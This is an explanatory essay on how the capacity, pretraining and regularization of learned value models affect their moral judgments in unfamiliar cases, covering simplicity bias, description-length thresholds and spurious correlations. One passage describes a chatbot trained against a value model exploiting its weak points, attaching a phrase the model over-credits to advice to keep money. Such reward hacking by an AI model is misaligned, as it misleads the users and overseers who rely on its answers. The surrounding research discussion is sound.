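# How the Capacity of a Learned Value Model Affects Its Moral Judgments in Unfamiliar Situations

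## What a learned value model is, and what capacity and unfamiliar cases mean

A learned value model is a neural network trained on human judgments of many examples to score how good an action, a situation or an answer is. Chatbot developers use such models to pick the best of several answers and to train the chatbot itself to give better ones. Machine ethics researchers use them to predict whether people would call an act wrong. Nobody can collect judgments on every case in advance, so it matters how the model scores cases unlike the ones it learned from. Researchers disagree about whether a model with little room for complicated rules handles such cases better than a model with a lot of room. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "small", "unfamiliar" and "faithful" each have several meanings.

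### From comparisons to a score

A value model usually begins as a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The network converts a passage into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation. Developers then add a linear head, which multiplies each number by its own weight and sums the results into a single score, r (Razin, Lin and colleagues, *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). Training adjusts the head, and usually the network beneath it, until the scores fit the human judgments.

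Those judgments come in two main forms. An ethics classifier learns from single situations, each with a label. The best-known collection of these is ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has more than 130,000 examples, and one part consists of short first-person stories labeled "wrong" or "not wrong". A reward model learns from comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as often easier and more reliable than scoring each answer.

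The usual bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in two steps. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, and the fraction simplifies to

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

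The sigmoid squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the average over all pairs of

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a cashier hands a shopper £20 too much, and she asks what to do. Answer A tells her to take the money back. Answer B tells her to keep it, since the shop will never notice. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would pick A. If the rater picked A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

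Only the difference between the two scores affects the probability. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. Nobody can tell from a score of 1.2 whether returning the money is a duty or merely the nicer option. The formula also matters for capacity, because if every rater picks A, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The loss never reaches its minimum at any finite gap, so something else has to stop the model from widening the gap further. A common method is to pass through the data only once.

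*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the model also assumes about raters: their preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines those preferences, only differences between these numbers matter, and each comparison is independent of the others and of who made it. Most of these assumptions are doubtful for moral judgments. Raters who put honesty before kindness do not share a scale with raters who do the reverse, but the training data will typically pool their judgments.

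Some value models have no linear head. Direct preference optimization scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under the original one. A generative judge is a language model that receives written instructions and gives its verdict in words. The common measure for all of them is accuracy on pairs kept out of training, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

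### What "capacity" can refer to

Capacity is how wide a range of rules a model can learn from given data, but people use the word, or looser ones such as "size" and "scale", for four quantities that can vary independently.

The most visible measure of capacity is parameter count, the number of adjustable weights in the network. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, train reward models that range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. But parameter count is a poor proxy for the complexity of the rule a network learns, as Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) defends an alternative called effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in the space of weights that the data determine. A direction along which the loss curves with strength λ contributes λ / (λ + α), where α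 is a fixed constant. Steep directions, in which a small change ruins the fit, count as nearly one, and flat directions count as nearly zero. With α = 1, three directions with curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 add up to about 1.9 rather than 3.

Breadth of pretraining is separate from capacity. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, two of the language models that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on ETHICS, share an architecture, but RoBERTa-large was pretrained on about ten times as much text. A network pretrained on thousands of stories about betrayal may already have an internal feature that tracks betrayal. Training on the moral labels then only has to connect that feature to the score. A network without the feature has to learn it from the much smaller set of moral labels.

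Capacity can also mean the number of weights that training is allowed to change. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) distinguishes full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, head-only training, which updates only the last layer, and low-rank adaptation, which falls in between. Low-rank adaptation freezes a weight matrix of d rows and k columns and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that r × (d + k) numbers are trainable instead of d × k, where r is the chosen rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1/256 as many. By this measure, a 70-billion-weight model has very little capacity if only its head is trained.

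The remaining quantity is the strength of regularization, meaning any constraint in training that keeps a model from fitting its data as closely as it could. The standard example is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives as a form of capacity control. Other examples are dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of the network during training, and making only a single pass through the data. Freezing most of the weights also constrains the model, so this quantity partly overlaps with the one in the previous paragraph, but a developer can increase a penalty without freezing any weights.

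### Why a small model is not a strongly regularized one

Wilson explains that a small model and a large, heavily regularized one are limited in different ways, though people often treat them as equivalent. A small model has a restriction bias, which means there are some rules it cannot represent. A large regularized model has a soft bias. It can represent nearly any rule, but training penalizes complexity, so it learns a more complex rule only when the improved fit to the data outweighs the penalty.

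His running example is curve fitting. One can fit points with a quadratic, which has no terms beyond x², or with a fifteenth-order polynomial plus a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the points lie on a straight line, both methods give a nearly straight line. If the points follow a curve with several bends, the quadratic misses the bends no matter how many points there are, while the penalized polynomial uses higher-order terms as evidence for them accumulates.

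The same applies when a model is fitted to moral judgments instead of points. Suppose the training cases teach that lying is wrong, except to keep a surprise party secret or to hide a refugee from the police. A model that is too small can't represent the exceptions, so it will condemn the surprise party lie even after a thousand examples in which that lie is acceptable. A restrained large model will also condemn it after two examples, but probably not after two hundred.

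Shrinking a language model reduces both its knowledge of the world and its flexibility, whereas a penalty in fine-tuning reduces only its flexibility. A large model that can barely move from its pretrained state has to judge new cases mostly by what it learned in pretraining. Its judgments may look stable and sensible while reflecting internet text more than the raters' views.

None of this shows that the simpler rule is right. Trained networks tend to adopt the simpler of the rules that fit their data, which is called simplicity bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the claim that this bias is good as a further assumption. That assumption is not safe for moral data, because a very simple rule such as "the longer and politer answer is better" may fit many comparisons.

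### How a case can be unfamiliar

A case is off-distribution when it differs systematically from the training cases. For reward models, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) varied the question, the answer or both. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change in the question prompt shift and a change in the answer response shift. Moral cases require two further distinctions.

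The simplest kind of unfamiliar case is one about a new topic. For example, a model that learned from disputes over money, chores and office gossip might have to judge whether a woman should tell her estranged brother that she has just tested positive for a hereditary disease. The case involves the familiar considerations of candour, privacy and harm, but with new vocabulary and facts.

A familiar question can come with answers in an unfamiliar style. For example, the shopper asks about her £20 again, but the candidate answers come from a different language model, which writes four paragraphs with headings where the training answers had two sentences. If the long answer recommends keeping the money and the short one recommends returning it, a value model that has learned to score longer answers higher will favor the wrong answer, even though it has seen the question before. Razin and colleagues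 isolate the purest version of this, in which paraphrase or translation changes an answer's words but not its meaning.

A new structure of dilemma is harder to spot, because each of its elements may be familiar. ETHICS deliberately leaves out ambiguous dilemmas. Breaking into a building counts as wrong there, although a firefighter may have to do it. A classifier can therefore learn from thousands of clear cases about promises and thousands about injuries without seeing one in which a man must break a promise to his daughter to help a stranger at the roadside. Such conflicts multiply quickly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets seven moral principles from psychology against each other in pairs, in choices between military targets, which makes 21 conflicts. Labels that cover each principle separately would not settle any of these conflicts.

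The last kind arises when a language model is trained to score highly on the value model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a reward model must be accurate even on situations the learning system has never visited, because the system will explore them. If the value model gives slightly too much credit to the phrase "after weighing everyone's dignity", a chatbot trained for a high score will soon attach the phrase to advice to keep the £20. High accuracy on new topics doesn't guarantee accuracy on such answers, because training steers them toward the value model's weak points, whereas new topics arise independently of those points.

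### What would count as getting it right

When a held-out case has a label, a verdict is right if it matches the label, but many unfamiliar cases have no label. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that people's behaviour reveals preferences only about choices they face, so it provides little evidence about rare situations such as emergencies, even when those situations matter most. Faithful generalization means judging new cases by the considerations the training judgments were meant to convey. Someone could check this against at least three standards.

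One standard is agreement with the majority. It is easy to apply, since researchers can always poll people about the new case, and most measurements rely on it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Delphi, a model that gives verdicts on short descriptions of everyday acts, defends this standard by arguing that averaging many moral judgments may approach the truth, much as the average of many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. The analogy works only if the errors are independent, because a prejudice that most raters share does not average out. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Delphi, objects more broadly that ethics is a process of debate and dissent, and that one can expect such a model only to mimic the population that supplied its data.

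A more demanding standard is what the raters would say on reflection, once they knew the facts and had time to hear objections. This is close to what Gabriel calls informed preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a reason to prefer this standard. It argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a quick choice between two answers is evidence about those values and not the target itself. However, reflective judgments are expensive to collect, and they may depend on which objections the raters happen to hear.

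The third standard is a stated principle. *Do large language models rank moral values?* argues that nobody can evaluate judgments about moral tradeoffs without first committing to a set of principles. Stated principles make it possible to check a model's answer even in a case that no human has judged, at least when the principles are ranked by priority. The paper does not favor any particular ranking and instead tests whether the model's own choices form a consistent one. Consistency is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a model could rank the principles consistently but in the wrong order.

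The standards can conflict on a single case. A nurse tells a patient with dementia that her husband is "out at the shops", though he died years ago. Suppose 60 of 100 people call the lie wrong when asked quickly, but 70 of the same 100 accept it after learning that hearing the truth brings her fresh grief every morning. The lie breaks a rule against deception either way. A value model that approves of the lie is then faithful to the raters' judgment on reflection, but not to their quick judgment or to the rule.

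Two judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, so Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, use the majority label only as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". For example, a person may condemn an act as a breach of trust while a model condemns it as disrespectful. They will agree when an act is both, but not when it is only one, such as politely passing on a secret.

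### Rival expectations

The case for small or strongly regularized models rests on the standard account of overfitting. A constrained model makes cruder errors but varies less from one sample of data to the next than a flexible model, which also fits the noise in its sample. On this view, a small value model learns a broad rule, lacks the capacity to learn the quirks of particular raters, and applies the rule largely unchanged to unfamiliar cases. Its accuracy should therefore start lower than a larger model's but fall less in those cases. The argument assumes that the broad rule is the intended one, but the rule may instead be a shortcut based on a feature, such as length, that predicts the labels without being the reason for them.

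Others expect large models to do better because they already have the relevant concept. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argue that pretraining works like a compression scheme for later tasks, and that a larger model needs fewer free parameters to express a new task. If that holds for morality, a few thousand judgments are enough to pick out "breach of trust" from the concepts the model already has, and the concept then applies to cases about hereditary diseases as readily as to cases about shop tills. The risk is that the model also has similar concepts, such as "what raters tend to approve of", and that the judgments are consistent with both.

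Capacity may instead have no fixed effect of its own. If the training data contain cases that separate the real reason from the shortcut, and pretraining supplied the relevant concept, models of many sizes should do well. Otherwise, size should mostly change how they fail. Larger models would then do better on some datasets and worse on others. A proper test would vary size alone while holding pretraining, data and regularization fixed, which is hard to do. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe the ideal experiment, which applies one pretraining method across many model sizes, but say they lacked the resources to run it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned publicly released models and could not see what text those models had been pretrained on.

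## Why training settles on one rule when several fit the same judgments

Human judgments rarely fit only one rule. If the more considerate advice in the training data was usually also the more polite advice, a rule that favors politeness fits about as well as the intended one. The two rules favor different answers when a curt reply tells the shopper to return the £20 and a charming one tells her to keep it. The data doesn't settle that case, so the model's verdict depends on which kind of rule the training method tends to find. The best-studied tendency is simplicity bias.

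Developers might hope that this bias works in their favor. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it, the hope is that human feedback comes so close to encouraging human values that the simplest way to fit the feedback is to adopt the intended behavior. The paper cites experiments on weak-to-strong generalization as support. In these experiments, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrects some of their errors without access to the true answers.

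The hope that training will settle on the intended rule depends on that rule being simpler than every other rule that fits about as well, and preference data contain many simple competitors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language models acting as judges favored structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time, and traced such biases to the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches labeled text for surface features that predict the label. On the safety questions of RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, an apologetic refusal predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. On the mathematics questions, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. Refusing may well have been right in the safety cases, but a value model that had learned only "apologies are good" would also do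 very well on them.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Simplicity bias had been used to explain why neural networks work, but experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) also made it a worry. The paper illustrates the problem with the task of telling white swans from bears. A rule based only on color is right except about polar bears, while a rule based on shape is nearly always right but has a more complicated boundary. The paper defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature.

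They then built artificial data in which each example is a list of 50 numbers, and any one of those numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly. In one position, the number is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones, so a single cut separates the two classes. In each of the other positions, the classes alternate across five bands of values, so separating them takes four cuts.

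Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling feature values across the examples and retesting the network. Shuffling the simple feature lowered the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features together changed neither its predictions nor its confidence. The results were the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were learnable.

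A version with images gave the same result. Each image stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 on a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only photographs.

In one experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature until it could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks used the simple feature anyway and got about 5% of new cases wrong, even though these came from the same distribution as the training data. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight penalties did not fix this. On the data where every feature predicted all labels, the bias toward the simple feature also persisted with dropout and when several networks were averaged.

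These were small or medium-sized networks trained from scratch on data that combined a very simple feature with much more complicated ones, so the all-or-nothing outcome is probably an extreme case. But Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, give a reason to expect the problem to be worse for complicated tasks. The more complex the intended rule is, the more accidental patterns are simpler than it. Moral judgment is presumably among the tasks most affected.

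They also explain why a better training method can't fully solve the problem using the same data. If every bird in the data appears against a blue sky, the labels fit "bird" and "blue sky" equally well. Choosing between the two requires outside information, such as photographs of birds on the ground. Their method trains a collection of models, penalizing any two that rely on the same features, then uses outside evidence to choose among them.

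### The cost of stating a rule

Networks don't always stay with the simplest rule. Image classifiers, for example, learn rules complex enough to recognize a truck. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers an account, based on description length, of when networks move to a more complex rule.

If a colleague already has a set of cases, we can send her the raters' verdicts one by one, or we can send a rule that predicts them and then only the information she needs to correct its predictions. If the rule gives the actual verdict a probability q, sending that verdict takes a further −log₂ q bits. That is 0.15 bits for a verdict to which the rule gave a 90% probability, and 3.3 bits for one to which it gave 10%.

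Part of this cost is unavoidable, because raters are inconsistent and even the best possible rule would sometimes be surprised. That part is the same for every rule, so Marty and colleagues drop it. What remains for a rule p is

total cost of p = L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, N is the number of training cases, and D(p) is the average number of excess bits per case, compared with using the true probabilities. Their idealized learner adopts the rule with the lowest total.

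The cost of stating a rule is paid once, while the excess cost grows with every case. A simple, inaccurate rule is therefore cheapest at first and a complex, accurate one is cheapest eventually. Setting the two totals equal gives the switching point:

N = (L(complex) − L(simple)) / (D(simple) − D(complex)).

The numerator is the extra cost of stating the complex rule, and the denominator is what it saves on each case.

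Marty and colleagues apply this comparison to three kinds of rule. A shortcut is cheap to state and predicts moderately well. A robust rule uses only the features that determine the label everywhere. A third, more elaborate rule adds clues about where each case came from. That makes it the best predictor on the training data, but the clues may mean nothing elsewhere. The robust rule has to become cheaper than the shortcut, which gives a lower threshold:

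N_min = (L(robust) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(robust)).

It also has to remain cheaper than the elaborate rule, which gives an upper one:

N_max = (L(elaborate) − L(robust)) / (D(robust) − D(elaborate)).

The learner adopts the robust rule when the amount of data is between N_min and N_max. If N_min is larger than N_max, no amount of data leads it to the robust rule, and it switches directly from the shortcut to the elaborate rule as the data grow.

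Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly a network learns the rule, since nobody can read it directly from the network's weights. They train networks on larger and larger samples, record how much worse each one predicts the next batch than the final network does, and add up the differences. A rule that a network learns from a few examples is simple for that network. L therefore depends on both the rule and the learner, so the same rule can be simple for one model and complex for another.

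### A test with colored digits

In the experiment, a small network classified handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. The robust feature was the digit's shape. Marty and colleagues then added misleading cues in two separate setups to look for the two thresholds.

The experiment on the lower threshold used tinted digits. High digits were red and low digits green in three quarters of the images, and the colors were reversed in the rest. A network that used only color would be right 75% of the time and need at least 0.81 excess bits per image to encode the labels, whereas shape predicted every label. Networks relied on color when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

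For the upper threshold, the researchers made the two color schemes equally common, so that color alone did not predict the label. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict the label correctly at most 85% of the time. Each image had a watermark along its edge, drawn from 50 patterns for one color scheme and 50 for the other. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the color scheme from the watermark and then use the color to determine the label. As the sample size grew, reliance on shape rose to a peak at intermediate sizes, then fell as the networks switched to the watermarks.

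The theory also predicted where the switches would occur, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points across all configurations. Networks switched to shape earlier when the color cue was noisier, and switched away from shape later when the set of watermarks was larger. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a jump because it lets a learner use only one kind of feature at a time.

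This is good evidence about the amount of data but weaker evidence about capacity, because every network had the same two hidden layers of 256 units and started from random weights. Also, no single dataset contained all three rules. Marty and colleagues suggest from the theory that pretraining shortens the description of the robust rule, but they did not test this.

### Three rules for judging advice

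An invented example shows what the theory would imply for a value model. The numbers are made up, and nobody has measured them for real moral judgments. The training data are comparisons between two pieces of advice, and three rules fit them to some degree:

- The politeness rule says that the politer answer is better.
- The harm-and-consent rule favors the answer that avoids hurting people or overriding their wishes.
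- The source rule also uses signs of who wrote each answer and who rated it. It might register, for instance, that one group of raters forgives white lies and mostly saw answers from one particular chatbot.

| Rule | Bits to state | Excess bits per comparison | Total for 1,000 comparisons | Total for 100,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 20,100 | 200,100 |
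| Harm and consent | 2,000 | 0.02 | 2,020 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Source | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The harm and consent rule takes 1,900 more bits to state than the politeness rule but saves 0.18 bits per comparison, so it needs fewer bits in total after 1,900 / 0.18, or about 10,600 comparisons. The source rule takes another 18,000 bits to state and saves a further 0.02 bits per comparison, so it needs the fewest bits after 900,000 comparisons. Between 10,600 and 900,000 comparisons, the learner judges by harm and consent. With less data, it would judge by politeness and approve of the charming answer that tells the shopper to keep the money. With over 900,000 comparisons, it would use the source rule, which would do very well on new comparisons from the same raters and chatbots but could fail as soon as either changed.

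Suppose a second value model is built on a language model with broader pretraining. It already has concepts close to harm and consent, so encoding that rule takes 500 bits. But it is also better at recognizing writing styles and types of rater, so encoding the source rule takes 5,000. The politeness rule still takes 100. The window now runs from 400 / 0.18, or about 2,200 comparisons, to 4,500 / 0.02, or 225,000.

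When trained on 5,000 comparisons, the less capable model judges by politeness and the more capable one by harm and consent. With 500,000 comparisons, the less capable model judges by harm and consent and the more capable one by source. A researcher who ran only the smaller experiment would report that more capable models generalize more faithfully, and one who ran only the larger would report the opposite.

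The result depends on which rules pretraining makes easier to learn, and we can't tell that just from knowing that a model is more capable. If pretraining made only harm and consent easier to learn, the window would run from about 2,200 to 975,000 comparisons, an improvement at both ends. If it made only the source rule easier to learn, the window would still open at 10,600 comparisons but would close at 150,000.

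### Whether human values have a short description

People in AI safety have long disagreed about how complex a rule like harm and consent is to state, though the dispute began over what goals an AI would pursue, not how a value model would score answers.

Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, argues that a full description of what people value is long. He starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life, knowledge, friendship, freedom, beauty and many other values that don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom, for example, doesn't seem to be just a means to happiness. People are happier with a little more freedom, but a powerful machine whose only goal was happiness would have no use for freedom if it could set brains directly to maximum bliss.

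He contrasts this with factual reasoning, which he thinks has a simple core, roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that match the evidence". Evolution selected people for their ability to answer questions such as where to find fruit, yet they were also able to discover general relativity. If ethics has no such core, good performance on several kinds of moral problem gives little assurance of good performance on an unfamiliar kind.

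Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, a machine with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing bytes could contain the requirement that someone is conscious to enjoy the result. His earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) predicts that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals will "contain almost nothing of worth". He also points out that labeled data may not contain the distinctions needed to determine every byte. If no training comparison depends on whether anyone is conscious, then under the description-length formula a clause about consciousness adds bits and saves none, so the idealized learner leaves it out no matter how much such data it receives.

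The strongest reply to the claim that human values need a long description is that language models have already learned most of that description. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) points out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and would do so openly when asked. He thinks the complexity of value shows that a machine has to learn human values instead of having a programmer write them down, but little else. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the values it can identify.

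Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify the learner. Yudkowsky's thesis concerns a machine that has to be complete without looking at humans any further. For a value model, what matters is the length of the description needed to convey the rule to a network that has already read a vast amount of human writing. That description can be short even if a description from scratch would be enormous. Barnett's argument doesn't remove the worry about fragility, because sensible answers to ordinary moral questions are weak evidence about a clause that those questions never test. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that much of the safety from an AI's motivations will come from the AI refusing dangerous options, and that the motivations behind those refusals need not be especially human-like.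 A value model that only has to screen out cruelty could likewise need much less than 1,000 bytes.

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason to expect the short description to exist. He calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarizes the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact positions of the molecules in a tree make no difference to someone across the field, so anything that has to predict the world efficiently will drop them and keep something like "tree". Networks trained only to predict do develop a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. Trees, like human values, are messy products of evolution, so messiness by itself doesn't rule out a simple representation. Wentworth put the chance that predictive training yields a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

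He was far less confident that training on human feedback would make use of it. Feedback is always a proxy for values, and a learner might model the process that produced the feedback instead. He hoped the data would be good enough for the learner to find that human values are a useful guide, but too poor for it to work out the details of that process. He warned that "this window may not even exist". Allowing for everything that could go wrong, he gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working.

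Wentworth's window resembles the one that Marty and colleagues derived six years later. Both close when it becomes worthwhile to model the source of the labels, though his depends on the quality of the data and theirs on the quantity. The source rule in the invented example is a small version of what Wentworth feared.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether human concepts have a reasonably short translation into an AI's internal language. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he expects some overlap on concepts like "electron", but much less on concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's makeup, such as "easy to understand". He counts human values among the latter. A good answer from another commenter is that anything predicting people has to represent how they see themselves, because their self-image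 affects what they do. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Wentworth agreed on the point in their exchange that matters more for value models. Yudkowsky said he also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI at an intended concept, even when a fairly short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and that his hopes rest on other methods. So a short description of human values would help but would not be enough. The rival concept of what raters approve of may be just as short, and which one training settles on depends on the difference between their total penalties.

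### Does a smaller model give safer judgments?

The simplest argument for small value models depends on two doubtful claims: a smaller model learns a simpler rule, and a simpler rule gives safer judgments in unfamiliar cases.

A network that can represent a rule won't necessarily tend to learn it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* that early in training, the influential units of a two-layer network cluster around a few directions, which depend on the data and not on the number of units. A wide network therefore behaves at first like a much narrower one. In the cases they analyzed further, simplicity bias grew stronger late in training, which suggests that when training stops may matter more than width. The proof covers small networks that start with tiny weights. Pretrained language models differ because a larger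 one usually has more concepts readily available, and length bias in reward models has been found to decline with size.

A model's size limits the rules it can represent, but the effect depends on where the limit falls. In the invented example, a model that can't hold a rule longer than 1,500 bits judges by politeness even after a million comparisons. A limit of 10,000 bits would be ideal because it leaves room for harm and consent but permanently excludes the source rule. A model with 50,000 bits has room for the source rule and perhaps some memorized exceptions. The argument for small models depends on the unstated assumption that the limit falls in the middle range, and nobody knows where that range lies for real moral judgments.

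If a regularization penalty doubles the weight of L in the formula, both thresholds double, to about 21,100 and 1.8 million comparisons. This has the same effect on the choice of rule as halving the data. Strong regularization therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty. It can stop a model with too much data from adopting the source rule, but a model with too little data then needs even more comparisons to move beyond the politeness rule.

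Training's preference for simple rules causes errors whenever the simplest rule that fits the training data is a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a small change in the data can be enough to cause this. It compares stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, with Muon, a newer one that learns several features at a more even pace. The images showed digits together with a misleading pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, and gradient descent's stronger bias toward simple rules helped. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, the same bias led gradient descent to rely on the pixel, and Muon did better.

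A preference for simple rules can reduce accuracy even when there is no obvious shortcut. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, varied this preference by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. They used a search procedure to find the function that generalized best for each task. For classifying images, it found nothing much better than the usual functions. For predicting numerical values, for tabular data and for modular arithmetic, it found functions that make a network more likely to learn complex rules, and accuracy improved. The best level of complexity varied across 16 collections of tabular data. On images that paired a digit with a photograph, ordinary networks relied on the digit, while a different activation function shifted them partly toward the photograph.

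These were small networks, and none of the tasks was moral. But Teney and colleagues attribute the failures on tabular data to abrupt changes, where a small difference in the input, such as the day of the week, produces a large difference in the answer. Moral judgments also change abruptly. "He read her diary with her permission" and "he read her diary without her permission" differ by a few letters, and a rule smooth enough to treat similar sentences alike will get one of them wrong. Language models may partly avoid this problem, because their first layer assigns each word its own list of numbers and can place "with" and "without" far apart before any preference for smooth rules takes effect. Teney and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason language models are so flexible, but they don't test it.

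## How spare capacity lets a model memorize exceptions

A value model that has learned a shortcut gets training cases wrong when the shortcut misleads. A small model can reduce these errors only by finding a better rule. A large model can also memorize the right verdict for each exception and keep using the shortcut for everything else. It then makes no errors on its training data, but it has learned nothing that would help with new exceptions. This is the best argument for small value models. Experiments support it, though the main ones used photographs rather than moral judgments.

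### Larger image classifiers and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used two image datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Few of the men are blond, so gender is a useful shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against a matching background. The rare groups are blond men and birds on mismatched backgrounds. The researchers upweighted these groups by dividing the loss on each image by its group's share of the data, so that every group counted equally in training. They then recorded the error rate of the worst-performing group.

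For CelebA, they varied the width of an image network from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on new ones. Networks wide enough to fit every training image had a worst-group error above 60% on new ones. For Waterbirds, they fitted a simple classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a pretrained network. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came with 90 combinations. Classifiers that fitted all the training images had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. Average error fell as the models grew on both collections, so a developer looking only at the average would have picked a large model.

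Keeping the model small helped the rare groups only when training also gave them extra weight. When every image counted equally, models of every size did badly on the worst group, with errors above 50% on CelebA and around 44% on Waterbirds. Weighting the rare groups more heavily requires a group label for every training example.

### Why the shortcut can require less memorization

Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a simple linear classifier to explain why a large model keeps the shortcut when other rules fit the training data just as well. Each example has a core feature that reflects the true label, a shortcut feature, and a long list of random numbers. Any two of these lists have almost nothing in common, so the classifier can memorize an example by using its list to correct its score while barely changing the scores of the others.

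Among all the classifiers that fit the data, standard training without a penalty converges on the one with the smallest norm, which means the smallest sum of squared weights once the classifier clears a fixed margin on every example. Each memorized example adds to that sum. If the shortcut is very reliable outside the rare groups, a classifier that uses it has to memorize only the exceptions, and its squared norm is at most

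a + b × (number of exceptions).

A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorize every example on which that feature is too noisy to give the right answer. If this happens in a fixed share of cases, its squared norm is at least

c × (number of all examples),

where a, b and c are positive constants. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut has the smaller norm. This is the trade-off of the description-length account, with squared weights in place of bits.

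Upweighting makes no difference here once a classifier can fit every example, because training converges to the same solution with or without the weights. The formal theorem covers an extreme case, with at least 2,000 ordinary examples for each exception. In that case, a large enough classifier gets at least two thirds of some group wrong, while one without the random numbers can get less than a quarter of every group wrong.

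Simulations showed the same pattern at less extreme ratios. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them ordinary, a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while very large models leveled off at about 55%. Large models did better than all the small ones when the groups were equally common, and they also did best when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. Larger models therefore did worse only when the data had both a reliable shortcut and rare exceptions.

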